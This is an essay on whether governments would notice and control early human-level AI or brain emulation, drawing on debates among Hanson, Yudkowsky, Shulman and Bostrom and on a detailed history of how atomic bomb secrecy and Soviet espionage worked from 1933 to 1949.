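# Would governments notice and restrict early human-level AI or brain emulation? The record of state secrecy over technology

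## The question and how it arose

Whole-brain emulation means scanning a particular brain in detail and running a working model of it on a computer. Human-level AI means artificial intelligence that can do about the full range of human intellectual work. Writers on the future of technology often discuss the two together because either would give its owner a supply of skilled minds as software. Since at least 2008, some of these writers have disagreed about whether governments would recognise the importance of such a technology early and, if they did, whether they could keep it from others for long. The answers bear on whether a private company or a state would develop the technology first.

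An emulation project would need a scanner fine enough to record the structure of a brain, a way to translate the scan into a model of how the cells behave, and enough computing power to run the model. Because the model would copy what the brain already does, its builders would not need to understand intelligence in general, whereas the builders of human-level AI have no original to copy. The two technologies could have much the same economic effect. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* describes emulations as programs that could replace human labour in almost every part of the economy and that owners could copy cheaply. A firm with one good emulated engineer could run a thousand copies and pay only for the hardware.

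### Why a state might want control

The most obvious reason for governments to take an interest in human-level AI is the wealth it could create. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) think that if cheap machines could do nearly all human work, including scientific research, economic growth could plausibly become several orders of magnitude faster. They assume that such machines arrive and ask what would follow for policy.

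The military reason depends on the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI programs take over AI research and design their own successors, making progress far quicker than human researchers could. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that military planners should be interested in this rather than in robot weapons. A country slightly behind in drones can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones, but a country a few months behind in an intelligence explosion might end up many generations of technology behind. That could allow the leader to disarm its nuclear rivals safely. As evidence that long leads do occur, they noted that the first five nuclear powers first tested a bomb in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The argument depends on how much AI would speed up research. If it made research only twice as fast, a lead of a few months would matter about as much as it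 does now.

A government might also want control because it feared an accident. Before the 2011 debate, Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, noted that several authors wanted regulation to slow the field down, since people might otherwise have no time to supervise it. Shulman and Armstrong added that an accident would threaten everybody but only the winner would gain the benefits of coming first, so each competitor has a reason to take risks that all of them would prefer to avoid. They doubted a treaty would be easy to enforce. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, whereas AI research requires skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch scientists and machines across whole countries.

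"Government control" can mean either of two opposite policies. A state that mainly wants to win will spend heavily on its own project and hide it, while a state that mainly fears an accident will try to slow everyone, including itself.

### The exchange of 2008 and 2011

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued on their shared blog about how suddenly advanced AI would arrive. On 21 November Yudkowsky (2008), in *Life's Story Continues*, reviewed evolution's great innovations, such as cells and sex, and suggested that a process able to improve itself would outpace anything in that record. The next day Hanson posted a long scenario about brain emulations. He expected dozens of groups to attempt emulation once a project with a one per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. News of the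 first success would attract enormous investment, and he found it hard to see how the leader could stay much more than a year ahead. Governments play a small role in his scenario. A leading project might hire one to slow its competitors down, and regulators might take months or years to approve the product.

Shulman objected in the comments that governments would never stay in the background. He argued that emulations would push wages below what a human needs to live on and upset the military balance, and that democracies would have to either deny emulations the vote or hand them power. He doubted that any American or Chinese president "who understood the issues" would fail to nationalise a company about to release them. He thought governments would sooner let private citizens own nuclear missiles. In his own post the same day, Shulman added that states would use national security laws to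 seize the technology once they knew of it, so a company that wanted to stay independent would have to hide. It might, for instance, sell music and computer games online through an existing firm without saying who made them.

Hanson disagreed, writing, "This is nothing like nukes, which are only good for war." He thought firms and nations would adopt emulations, like any cheaper way of doing things, because it pays. The economist James Miller sided with Shulman and expected governments to spend trillions on emulation projects once it was obvious that cheap emulations were coming.

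All of Shulman's predictions here assume that the president understands the issues, or that if the government permitted private development, it would do so *knowingly*. He gave reasons why an informed state would act, but said little about how a state would become informed.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at the end of June 2011, at a private event of the trading firm Jane Street Capital. *Debating Yudkowsky* (Hanson 2011) gives the motion as the claim that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did of theirs. Yudkowsky spoke for the motion. The audience favoured it by 45 to 40 beforehand and opposed it by 33 to 32 afterwards, with many more people undecided. Hanson mainly argued that most innovation consists of many small improvements, which leak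 from one team to another before anyone gets far ahead.

Hanson conceded an exception for emulation. A brain model does not work at all until it is right, and then it works as well as the person who was scanned. If computing were already very cheap when a team got its model right, that team could run a great many fast copies at once. Hanson agreed that this would be dangerous but thought it relatively unlikely, because he expected computing to still be expensive at that point.

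An audience member then asked whether government classification, or some powerful body's wish to keep its innovations secret, might concentrate the technology in a few hands. Yudkowsky answered that what happens when the government tries to develop AI "is nothing", though he allowed that this might change over the next few decades. He thought progress came from finding very bright researchers and sparing them the progress reports that justify a grant, and that governments had been bad at this. "I'm not very afraid of the government," he said. Hanson said that a country in a total war would be wise to keep secret a technology with strong military uses and few others. But people too easily apply that thinking to peacetime, or to technologies several steps removed from any weapon, and there "you can often just screw it up by trying to keep it secret." He said a country usually gains more by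 sharing the technology. Yudkowsky replied that this was plausible in the way that economic proofs against the existence of war are plausible. When Hanson later asked why firms do not keep more secrets, Yudkowsky pointed out that the US National Security Agency (NSA) does keep them.

The claim that officials would not notice comes from a discussion of the debate on the forum LessWrong, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), where an opponent attributed it to Hanson. Hanson's own answer did not address the question. The opponent wrote that Hanson's points about leaky firms do not apply to nation-states, which start with a large share of the world's research resources and keep secrets better. Hanson's separate argument about states, according to this participant, was that governments are "too stupid to notice" early AI or brain emulation and see what it is about to do. By the same account,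 Hanson regarded the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, as a wartime anomaly, and thought that attempts to restrict encryption and supercomputers had not worked for long. The remark about wartime fits what Hanson said at Jane Street. The "too stupid to notice" wording is second-hand, and Hanson may well have put it more carefully.

The writer, probably Shulman, replied that a four-year delay, like the one between the American and Soviet bombs, would be very long for a technology that could drive an intelligence explosion. He also thought that secrecy had been much less worthwhile for encryption and supercomputers than it would be for human-level AI, so states would have more reason to persist with it. He granted that software is easier to steal. Two months earlier, Shulman and Armstrong had drawn the same lesson from the dates of the nuclear tests, and Shulman's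 2008 comments had also stressed what states can do.

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion noted that this reply addressed how long a government could hold a technology, but not whether it would notice the technology in the first place. He found it hard to believe that the NSA or IARPA, the agency that funds research for American intelligence, would miss it, since noticing is their job. He was less sure that the generals would take their own scientists seriously and then get approval from above.

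### Bostrom's prediction

Three years later, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described what might make a government look for AI projects. Carrigan quotes the passage at length in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*. Bostrom wrote that intelligence agencies did not appear to be searching very hard for promising AI projects, presumably because hardly anyone thought superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human mental capacities, was near. Once prestigious scientists commonly believed that there was a substantial chance of it arriving soon, the major agencies would probably begin to monitor the relevant researchers. A state could then promptly nationalise any project that showed enough progress. If the danger persuaded political elites, they might regulate or outlaw civilian work in sensitive areas.

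The amount of monitoring needed depends on the aim. An agency might need to watch only the few projects with the most resources to keep track of the leading one. It would have to watch small groups and individuals too if it wanted to stop all unauthorised work, although Bostrom thought that emulation would be easier to police than AI because it needs heavy equipment.

Mark Carrigan, a sociologist, calls the passage politically naive. He objects most that, as he reads it, it assumes technology firms are not already part of the national security apparatus. He does not develop the point, but it implies that agencies with contracts and former colleagues inside a company could learn of a breakthrough well before scientists at large agreed that anything was coming. A state that can already get what it wants from a company also has less reason to nationalise it. The company's friends in government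 may help it avoid regulation, which would make Bostrom's expectations look exaggerated, as Carrigan's title suggests.

But the objection is not enough to refute Bostrom's first claim, because a company may sell software to an intelligence agency for years without anyone there thinking about superintelligence.

### Four steps and four questions

The debate conflates four things that can happen separately. First, someone in government hears of a technology. Second, officials with the power to act judge it strategically important, and it makes sense to say that the government has noticed only once this has happened. Third, the state funds or restricts the technology. Fourth, the action works, and outsiders trying to get the capability go without it for a useful length of time.

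Separating these steps changes what the examples can prove. The existence of the NSA and IARPA is a reason to think that someone will hear about the technology, but it is much weaker evidence that a president or minister will be convinced. Hanson reportedly thinks officials would misjudge the technology, yet encryption and supercomputers are poor evidence for that, because governments restricted both and must have thought them important. If those restrictions soon failed, that is evidence about how effective restrictions are. The four-year gap between the bombs is also evidence about effectiveness, and does not show that governments would notice in the first place. Bostrom's forecast moves quickly from belief among scientists to surveillance and then to nationalisation, but a government could stop at any point along the way.

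History can help here if one puts the same questions to each case:

1. When did experts know that the technology was possible?
2. When did a state act?
3. What did it restrict?
4. How long did the restriction keep others out?

The *notice lag* is the time between experts knowing that a technology is possible and a state committing serious effort to develop or control it. A long lag may mean that officials failed to understand the technology, or that they understood it and decided it was not worth the money. The *holding time* is how long secrecy or a restriction keeps a capability from determined outsiders. A rival's delay can overstate the holding time, because the rival may have been slow mainly for lack of money or interest.

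What a government can restrict depends partly on the legal tool it uses. Classification limits information to people the state has cleared. It works best on the state's own employees and contractors. An outsider who makes the same discovery independently can usually publish it, although American law on nuclear weapons is an important exception. In the United States, a secrecy order forbids an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application. It can cover entirely private work, but only if the inventor applies for a patent.

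Export controls require a licence to supply goods, software or know-how to foreigners, sometimes including those inside the country. Domestic customers can normally still buy and use the product. In nationalisation, the state takes ownership of a company or project, with or without compensation. A government can get much of the same control over a privately owned company through contracts and binding orders, so a change of ownership is not the only sign that a state has taken charge.

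## How five governments noticed the atomic bomb, 1933–1942

Officials in several countries heard about atomic bombs before the Second World War began, and they reacted very differently. Their early knowledge is a reason to doubt Hanson's reported view that the Manhattan Project was a wartime anomaly.

The news was that uranium nuclei can split, a process called nuclear fission. In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence, which Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained, that a uranium nucleus breaks into two large pieces when it absorbs a neutron, an uncharged particle found in atoms. Each fission releases very little energy by everyday standards. But if each also releases more than one neutron, and those neutrons split further nuclei, the number of fissions grows exponentially. This chain reaction can run a reactor if it is controlled, or destroy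 a city if it is not. Uranium releases about 2.5 neutrons per fission, but some escape or get absorbed, so it was not obvious in 1939 that a chain reaction would work. Only uranium-235, about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, splits easily, and it is very expensive to separate because it is chemically identical to the rest.

### Szilard's secret patent

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction five years before anyone knew about fission. As Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences*, he read in September 1933 that Lord Rutherford, a leading nuclear physicist, had called industrial atomic energy "moonshine". Crossing a London street, he realised that an element that absorbed one neutron and gave off two could sustain a chain reaction if enough of it were in one place. He knew of no such element, and he failed to raise the £2,000 he wanted to test the elements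 one by one. He applied for a patent anyway in spring 1934. He had read H. G. Wells's novel about a war with atomic bombs and did not want the idea to become public. In Britain, a patent could stay secret only if the inventor assigned it to the government.

Szilard explained his ideas at the army's research department in Woolwich on 27 September 1935. On 8 October, Coombes (1935), the War Office's director of artillery, wrote to Szilard's agents that his department saw no need for secrecy. The Admiralty, however, accepted the patent in February 1936, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, and it stayed sealed until 1949.

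This is weak evidence that British officials could not recognise an important technology. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian argues that people could reasonably have taken Szilard for a crank, because his patent required a nuclear reaction that nobody had found and no experiment supported his guesses about it. The Admiralty doesn't deserve much credit for foresight either, since it kept the patent secret but paid for no research.

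Wellerstein thinks Szilard mainly wanted to show the idea to military reviewers who might fund it, whereas Szilard remembered wanting to keep it secret. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of Katja Grace's study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, leaves his motive open and concludes that the patent achieved neither aim. By December 1938 Szilard had given up and asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he heard about fission and cancelled the request. Early 1939 is therefore a fairer starting point than 1933 for measuring how quickly governments reacted.

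### The campaign for silence

The chain reaction was an easy idea to have once fission had been discovered. According to Ord (2022), *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, only two people had thought of it in the six years before the discovery. Enrico Fermi in New York, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California then thought of it independently within about a week.

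Szilard, by now also in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to share their results privately and publish nothing that could help Germany build a bomb. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" He explained that the chance of a chain reaction was remote, perhaps ten per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

Weart's *Scientists with a secret* uses old letters and interviews to reconstruct how close Szilard came to succeeding. By mid-March 1939 two teams at Columbia University, one with Szilard and one with Fermi, had shown that fission releases neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to keep the result secret. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific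 morality, but he went along with the majority and arranged for the journal to hold the papers.

Then they learned that Joliot-Curie's team had just announced the same thing in *Nature*. Fermi said there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the crucial number of neutrons each fission releases. He expected that if the Americans kept their results secret, Joliot-Curie would have to do the same, because otherwise they could read his results while he couldn't read theirs.

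On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who was first, but have the printing delayed. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did a rival group in Washington. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts but agreed to go along. On 7 April Joliot-Curie answered that he would publish.

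Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and his team also worried that if other laboratories made the next discovery first, it would be harder to raise money for research on nuclear power. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Fermi had written to Joliot-Curie in February about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy, and Weart suggests that a request from Fermi or Bohr would have been more convincing. The French also thought, wrongly, that an American press release had already given away the main finding.

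The Columbia teams gave up on withholding their results and published in April. On 22 April the French published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Governments heard about the possibility through this publication, which Szilard had tried to prevent. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart thinks the paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences.

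Szilard had more success in 1940. That spring, the American government's uranium committee declined to impose secrecy, but an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves, and they did. Fermi, after losing his temper with Szilard, agreed to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and would therefore work well in a reactor. Louis Turner at Princeton held back a paper that pointed towards plutonium, an element that reactors produce and that can fuel a bomb. In June, as France was collapsing, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks he and his colleagues controlled what American physicists published on the subject, with no government involvement.

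The effect of the silence is harder to judge. German scientists measured carbon inaccurately, rejected it and relied on heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks Fermi's figure might have corrected their mistake and conceivably changed the course of the war. But Ord notes that Soviet physicists published a correct result on carbon in the *Physical Review* that same year, and that countries that could have used it seem not to have noticed. A paper by Fermi would have had more readers, but the Germans might have missed it too.

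### Five programmes

Germany responded fastest. On 29 April 1939, a week after the French paper appeared, German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a project in the War Office followed immediately. Ord describes Germany's commitment that year as moderate, a level Britain reached in 1940.

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugee physicists in England, changed the British view of what a bomb would require. Until then, physicists had imagined a device containing tons of natural uranium. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, estimated that about one pound of pure uranium-235 would be enough for an explosion equal to 1,000 tons of dynamite.

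They reached this estimate by considering fast neutrons. A reactor slows neutrons down because slow ones split uranium more readily, but slow neutrons take too long for a bomb. Frisch and Peierls calculated that a slow neutron needs about a ten-thousandth of a second to reach its next nucleus, and in about that time the heated uranium would expand far enough to stop the reaction. The result would be no stronger than an ordinary explosive. In pure uranium-235, fast neutrons can split enough nuclei for a much stronger explosion before the material flies apart. According to Ord, the Americans did not consider this design until the British told them about it two years later, and the Germans probably never did.

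Frisch and Peierls thought the cost of separating the uranium was "certainly not prohibitive". They knew of no defence against such a bomb except the threat of replying with another, so they urged Britain to start work at once, even if it never meant to use the bomb to attack. They also warned that any rumour connecting uranium separation with a bomb might give a German scientist the idea.

The government responded by setting up a committee code-named MAUD. According to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, the committee had concluded by July 1941 that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. Ten kilograms was more than twenty times the memorandum's estimate, but still small enough for a usable weapon.

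The other two powers moved more slowly or stopped. The Soviet Union had an official programme from 1939 but cut its priority when Germany invaded in 1941. Japan began seriously in 1941. Ord's comparison gives some sense of scale:

| Country | First official step | Scale of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | April 1939 | Moderate from 1939, with no industrial programme |
| Soviet Union | 1939 | About 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943 |
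| United States | October 1939 | About $15 million to September 1942, then about $1.8 billion |
| Britain | Spring 1940 | Moderate from 1940 |
| Japan | 1941 | Quickly reached about 100 researchers |

The order in which governments noticed does not predict which one built the bomb. Germany started a serious effort a week after the French paper, if a modest army project counts as one. The United States took six months from the paper to form a committee and almost three and a half years to start spending on an industrial scale. British scientists understood the bomb best by 1941, but according to Wellerstein they judged it too hard for Britain to build, though perhaps not very hard for the United States.

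### The American delay

The US Navy heard about uranium in spring 1939, when Fermi cautiously explained it to a group of officers and advisers. Nothing came of the meeting, though one adviser later telephoned a colleague to ask whether Fermi was a fascist.

Szilard then drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt and had the more famous Albert Einstein sign it on 2 August. The economist Alexander Sachs took it to the White House in October, and Roosevelt replied on 19 October that he had formed a committee. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), he believed that the United States could not risk letting Hitler be the only one with atomic bombs. By that account, Roosevelt had noticed the possibility of a bomb within six months of the French paper.

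Roosevelt's committee, under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, did not treat the matter as urgent. As Szilard remembered its first meeting, an army officer said that troop morale, not new weapons, wins wars. The physicist Eugene Wigner replied that in that case perhaps the army's budget could be cut. The officer then agreed to the $2,000 that Szilard wanted for graphite. The promised sum grew to $6,000, which did not arrive until spring 1940. In the meantime, nobody in the United States was doing experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium.

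Private industry showed no more interest. In October 1939 Szilard asked Union Carbide to lend him the graphite. He had not yet decided whether a company or the government should develop atomic energy. The company's research director said he was a gambling man but could not gamble with the stockholders' money.

Officials had their own reasons to avoid the risk. In June 1940 Briggs assembled a group of physicists to advise on the work, but told them at their first meeting that they would not meet again. He explained that if the government spent perhaps half a million dollars and the chain reaction failed, Congress might investigate, and it would look bad to have relied on foreigners or recent citizens.

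That same year Briggs's committee came under Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the government's new organisation for military research. Bush did not expand the programme at first. In May 1941 a scientific review reported on the potential of uranium but included little about a weapon, according to a history from Y-12, the Tennessee plant that later separated uranium for the bomb. According to Wellerstein, the Americans thought at about this time that reactors were probably feasible but that bombs would take too much effort for the current war. They had therefore looked into the bomb and concluded that it was not worth building yet.

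The British changed the Americans' minds. Bush received a draft of the MAUD reports in July 1941 through his organisation's London office. The news therefore reached him even though Briggs, in the familiar version of the story, locked up the reports he was sent until Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over in August to find out why nobody had replied. Briggs's own committee had not seen them, and the Nuclear Museum quotes Oliphant's verdict that "this inarticulate and unimpressive man had put the reports in his safe".

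Oliphant still made a difference by talking to people. He convinced Ernest Lawrence, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at Berkeley, and the two pressed the case in Washington. James Conant, Bush's deputy, had wanted to shelve uranium research until after the war, but in September he told the physicists that if such a weapon was possible, "we must do it first. We can't afford not to" (Nuclear Museum, 2014).

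Bush met Roosevelt on 9 October 1941 and, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, won his cautious approval. Bush could find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but he needed Roosevelt's further permission to start production. Another review in November estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, and that separating enough of it would cost $50–100 million. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December. Roosevelt returned the review with his "OK" on 19 January 1942, and the Department of Energy dates his approval of $500 million to December 1942.

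Ord's figure of $15 million up to September 1942 covers all American work, including the year after Bush met the president, so the Briggs committee probably spent only a small part of it. The next three years cost more than a hundred times as much. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts total spending from 1942 to 1945 at $1.89 billion, and at its peak the project employed about 125,000 people.

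Historians disagree about whether Einstein's letter mattered. The Department of Energy treats Roosevelt's decision in 1939 as the first of many that led to the bomb. Wellerstein told Grace that the bomb would probably have arrived at about the same time without the letter, because some other part of the government would have formed a similar committee and the real impetus came from Britain. MIRI also finds no sign that the committee caused the work to speed up later. Wellerstein's view fits the sequence of events better, since officials had known about the possibility of a bomb for two years and so little had come of it.

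### Why the Americans committed in 1941

Officials needed a reason to believe that a bomb would be ready in time for the war. The MAUD Committee told them how much uranium a bomb would need, how to separate it and when the bomb could be ready. Its members, unlike Szilard, also had a good reputation with Bush, Conant and Roosevelt.

Officials began the work on estimates that were far too low. Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that separated the uranium, eventually cost over a billion dollars, more than ten times the upper estimate of November 1941. When Bush asked for full production in late 1942, he expected to spend $400 million, about a fifth of the final bill. Frisch and Peierls had also underestimated both how much uranium was needed and how hard it would be to separate. Officials who knew the true cost in 1941 might well have refused to begin, so even a sound early warning can fail if it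 includes an accurate cost estimate.

Individual advocates mattered mostly when they reached somebody who could spend money. Szilard understood the danger before almost anyone, but he was a foreigner without a job. Wellerstein considers Vannevar Bush the most important person in starting the Manhattan Project, because Bush had the power to turn a small investigation into a programme to produce bombs.

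War explains the scale of the American project much better than it explains why governments noticed the bomb. Germany and the Soviet Union began official work before they were at war, and Thomson decided in peacetime to warn the British government. Roosevelt first approved uranium research in October 1939, about two years before Pearl Harbor, although war had already begun in Europe and he feared a German bomb. But by Ord's figures, the whole American programme cost as much as nine days of the country's war spending, and a peacetime Congress would have found its $1.8 billion cost much harder to accept.

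But war did not lead every country to build a bomb. The Soviet Union put its programme aside because it was fighting for survival, and Germany needed its workers and materials for other weapons. The United States had a strong motive and enough spare industry to build one. So Hanson's "anomaly" is a fair description of the spending but not of how governments learned about the bomb.

### Was there a race with Germany?

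Many of the scientists who pushed for an American bomb thought they were racing Hitler. Germany had discovered fission, had started an official project early, and had set aside much of a leading Berlin institute for uranium research since spring 1940. Y-12's *Vannevar Bush and Ernest Lawrence* recounts a warning the Americans received about the work of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's best-known nuclear physicist. It came with advice to hurry, though it also included a claim that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work.

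The race with Germany was largely one-sided. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against an industrial bomb programme because it expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. German physicists first tried an efficient reactor layout in February 1945, weeks before Allied troops reached them. By then the Americans had enormous factories making material for bombs. If fear of Germany made the American project possible, it led the United States to build the bomb years earlier than it otherwise would have, even though Germany had already dropped out. For the same reason, Szilard's secrecy may not have mattered much. MIRI judges that it probably slowed the Germans in expectation, but that they fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

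The decision of October 1941 was still defensible, because Germany had not yet given up and the Americans had little information about its progress. They have less excuse for doing so little to find out. Frisch and Peierls had suggested in 1940 that Britain look into German uranium purchases and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented what they considered the best separation method. Ord is surprised that the Allies appear to have done very little spying on the German programme until after the Normandy landings in June 1944, even though they repeatedly sabotaged its heavy water supply.

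One of Frisch and Peierls's mistakes may have made the fear of a German bomb harder to dispel. They thought a separation plant could be too small to attract attention, so failing to find one in Germany would have proved little. By 1943 the Americans were building Oak Ridge and knew how large such a plant had to be.

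## How long the secrets of the Manhattan Project held, 1942–1949

The construction site at Oak Ridge was too large to hide, so the US Army hid its purpose. Few of the Manhattan Project's 125,000 workers knew they were helping to build an atomic bomb. Germany never learned enough to react. The Soviet Union, an American ally in the war, knew about the Allied work from 1941 and later copied the bomb.

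### How the Army kept the secret

General Leslie Groves, who took over the project in September 1942, relied mainly on compartmentalization, which meant that people learned only what they needed for their own jobs. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss those jobs only with particular supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. The physicist Henry Smyth joked that because he ran two divisions, the rules forbade him to talk to himself, as Wellerstein (2013) recounts in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*.

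The project moved the scientists designing the bomb to Los Alamos, an isolated laboratory in New Mexico, because officials thought secrets would leak too easily from universities, according to Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*. Dividing secret work into compartments slows research, since a physicist who is stuck cannot ask a colleague in another compartment for help. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, insisted on weekly meetings where the senior scientists could talk freely, and the laboratory's isolation was supposed to keep what they said from getting out. Isolation did not protect the project from Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who was already a Soviet spy when he arrived with the British mission in August 1944.

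Wartime press censorship was voluntary, so the government had to ask newspapers to cooperate. In June 1943 the director of the Office of Censorship asked editors not to mention atomic energy or "atom smashing", according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Any editor who read the request could guess that the subject mattered.

In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* printed a columnist's description of a guarded "mystery city" in New Mexico. He named Los Alamos and Oppenheimer and repeated rumours of huge explosions and a beam that stopped aircraft engines. The censors prevented *Time* from following up the story. Groves considered having the columnist drafted and sent to the Pacific, but he turned out to be in his sixties. Wellerstein considers this the project's worst press leak and thinks Groves's secrecy worked partly through luck.

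Security officers investigated more than 1,500 leaks and about 100 suspected cases of espionage, according to the official history summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). The Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs was not arrested until 1950. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced their sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

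Groves also tried to control uranium, the project's chokepoint, meaning a scarce input through which a state can control a technology. The United States and Britain bought up foreign ore, and by the end of the war they controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade supply. This policy leaked too, and according to Ord, Moscow knew about it by February 1945.

The project kept its secret best from people who were not looking for it. It hid its spending in "black" budgets and told Congress very little. Most of the public knew nothing, although History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* cites Wellerstein's finding that the Army's atomic weapon was something of an open secret in Washington.

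German officials heard at least a rumour. *Heisenberg's Dresden story* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes how Heisenberg, held by the British after the war, recalled a man at the German Foreign Office telling him that the Americans had threatened to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. Yet when the BBC reported the bombing of Hiroshima, Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the bomb was atomic. Germany is a weak test of American secrecy, because it had no large bomb programme of its own and seems to have done little atomic spying.

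### What the missing papers gave away

From June 1940, American physicists kept their important work on fission out of the journals, as Szilard had wanted. That same year, two Soviet physicists, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. No American responded to the discovery in print. Igor Golovin, who later worked for the head of the Soviet bomb project, wrote in a passage reproduced by JF Ptak Science Books that this silence helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were building a bomb.

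In 1942 Flerov, by then a lieutenant in the Red Army, got hold of recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union build one too, according to Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

The better date for the Soviet inference is 1942, not the 1940 that Ord gives. The silence began in 1940, but the Nuclear Museum dates Flerov's letters to Stalin and the physicist Igor Kurchatov to 1942. That date also fits the historian David Holloway's chronology in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview*. Soviet nuclear research nearly stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941, and Stalin did not order a new project until 28 September 1942. Some physicists may have become suspicious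 earlier, but Flerov's letter to Stalin is the first clear sign that anyone told the government.

By then Moscow had better evidence from its spies. Holloway links Stalin's order to other intelligence, about German work on a bomb, so Flerov's letter may not have made much difference. But the letter shows a problem with secrecy that Szilard's campaign had not dealt with. When American physicists all stopped publishing at once, any attentive physicist abroad could guess why. Ord doubts that the Americans could realistically have avoided this.

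### What the spies delivered

John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, gave the Soviets a summary of the MAUD findings in September 1941. It reached Moscow by October, the month Bush explained the same findings to Roosevelt. The Soviet government did nothing with it for almost a year, partly because the German army was approaching Moscow and a bomb that would take years to build was no help. Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police, also suspected a trap because the information from his British spies seemed too good.

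When Kurchatov, who would lead the project, read the material in late 1942, he reported that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. Some of his colleagues could use the information. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, starting from an article that Peierls published openly in 1940, had calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium-235, the same figure as the MAUD Committee's.

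The spies' reports made the most difference in three areas: how to lay out a reactor, what a reactor could produce, and how to set off a plutonium bomb.

Soviet physicists had only considered mixing a reactor's uranium evenly into the graphite or heavy water that slows its neutrons. In 1940 they correctly worked out that such a reactor would not run on natural uranium, so they would first have to separate uranium-235. In March 1943 they learned from espionage that the Americans and British were working on reactors that used natural uranium. According to Ord, knowing that a solution existed was enough for them to realize almost immediately that they should arrange lumps of uranium in a regular lattice.

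The same month, they learned about plutonium. It offered a way around isotope separation because it is a different element from uranium, so ordinary chemistry can separate the two.

But a plutonium bomb is harder to set off. A simple uranium bomb fires one piece of fuel into another, like a gun. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and can start the chain reaction before the two pieces have come together, and the bomb fizzles. Los Alamos solved this with implosion, in which carefully shaped explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides. The Soviets had no plutonium to experiment on, and Holloway says that Fuchs's information about spontaneous fission was completely new to them. By October 1945 Fuchs had also given them a very detailed description of the bomb. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied that design for the first Soviet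 test because they were under pressure to work quickly.

Few of Kurchatov's colleagues knew that some of his ideas came from Soviet intelligence, and he gained a reputation for brilliant scientific intuition.

Estimates of how much time the spies saved the Soviet bomb project range from a year or less to two years. Ord gives one to two years as the usual figure and notes that the historian Richard Rhodes favours two, mainly because the Soviets heard about plutonium in March 1943 rather than in August 1945. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the Soviet test, says a year or two and cites Holloway's book. According to a Russian article on the online archive Libmonster, many scientists think the material from Fuchs saved a year at most.

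Rhodes's reason doesn't fully account for a saving of two years, since the Soviets did little more than laboratory work between those two dates. But without spies they would also have had to develop implosion themselves, which took Los Alamos from the summer of 1943 to July 1945. A saving of one to two years therefore seems reasonable.

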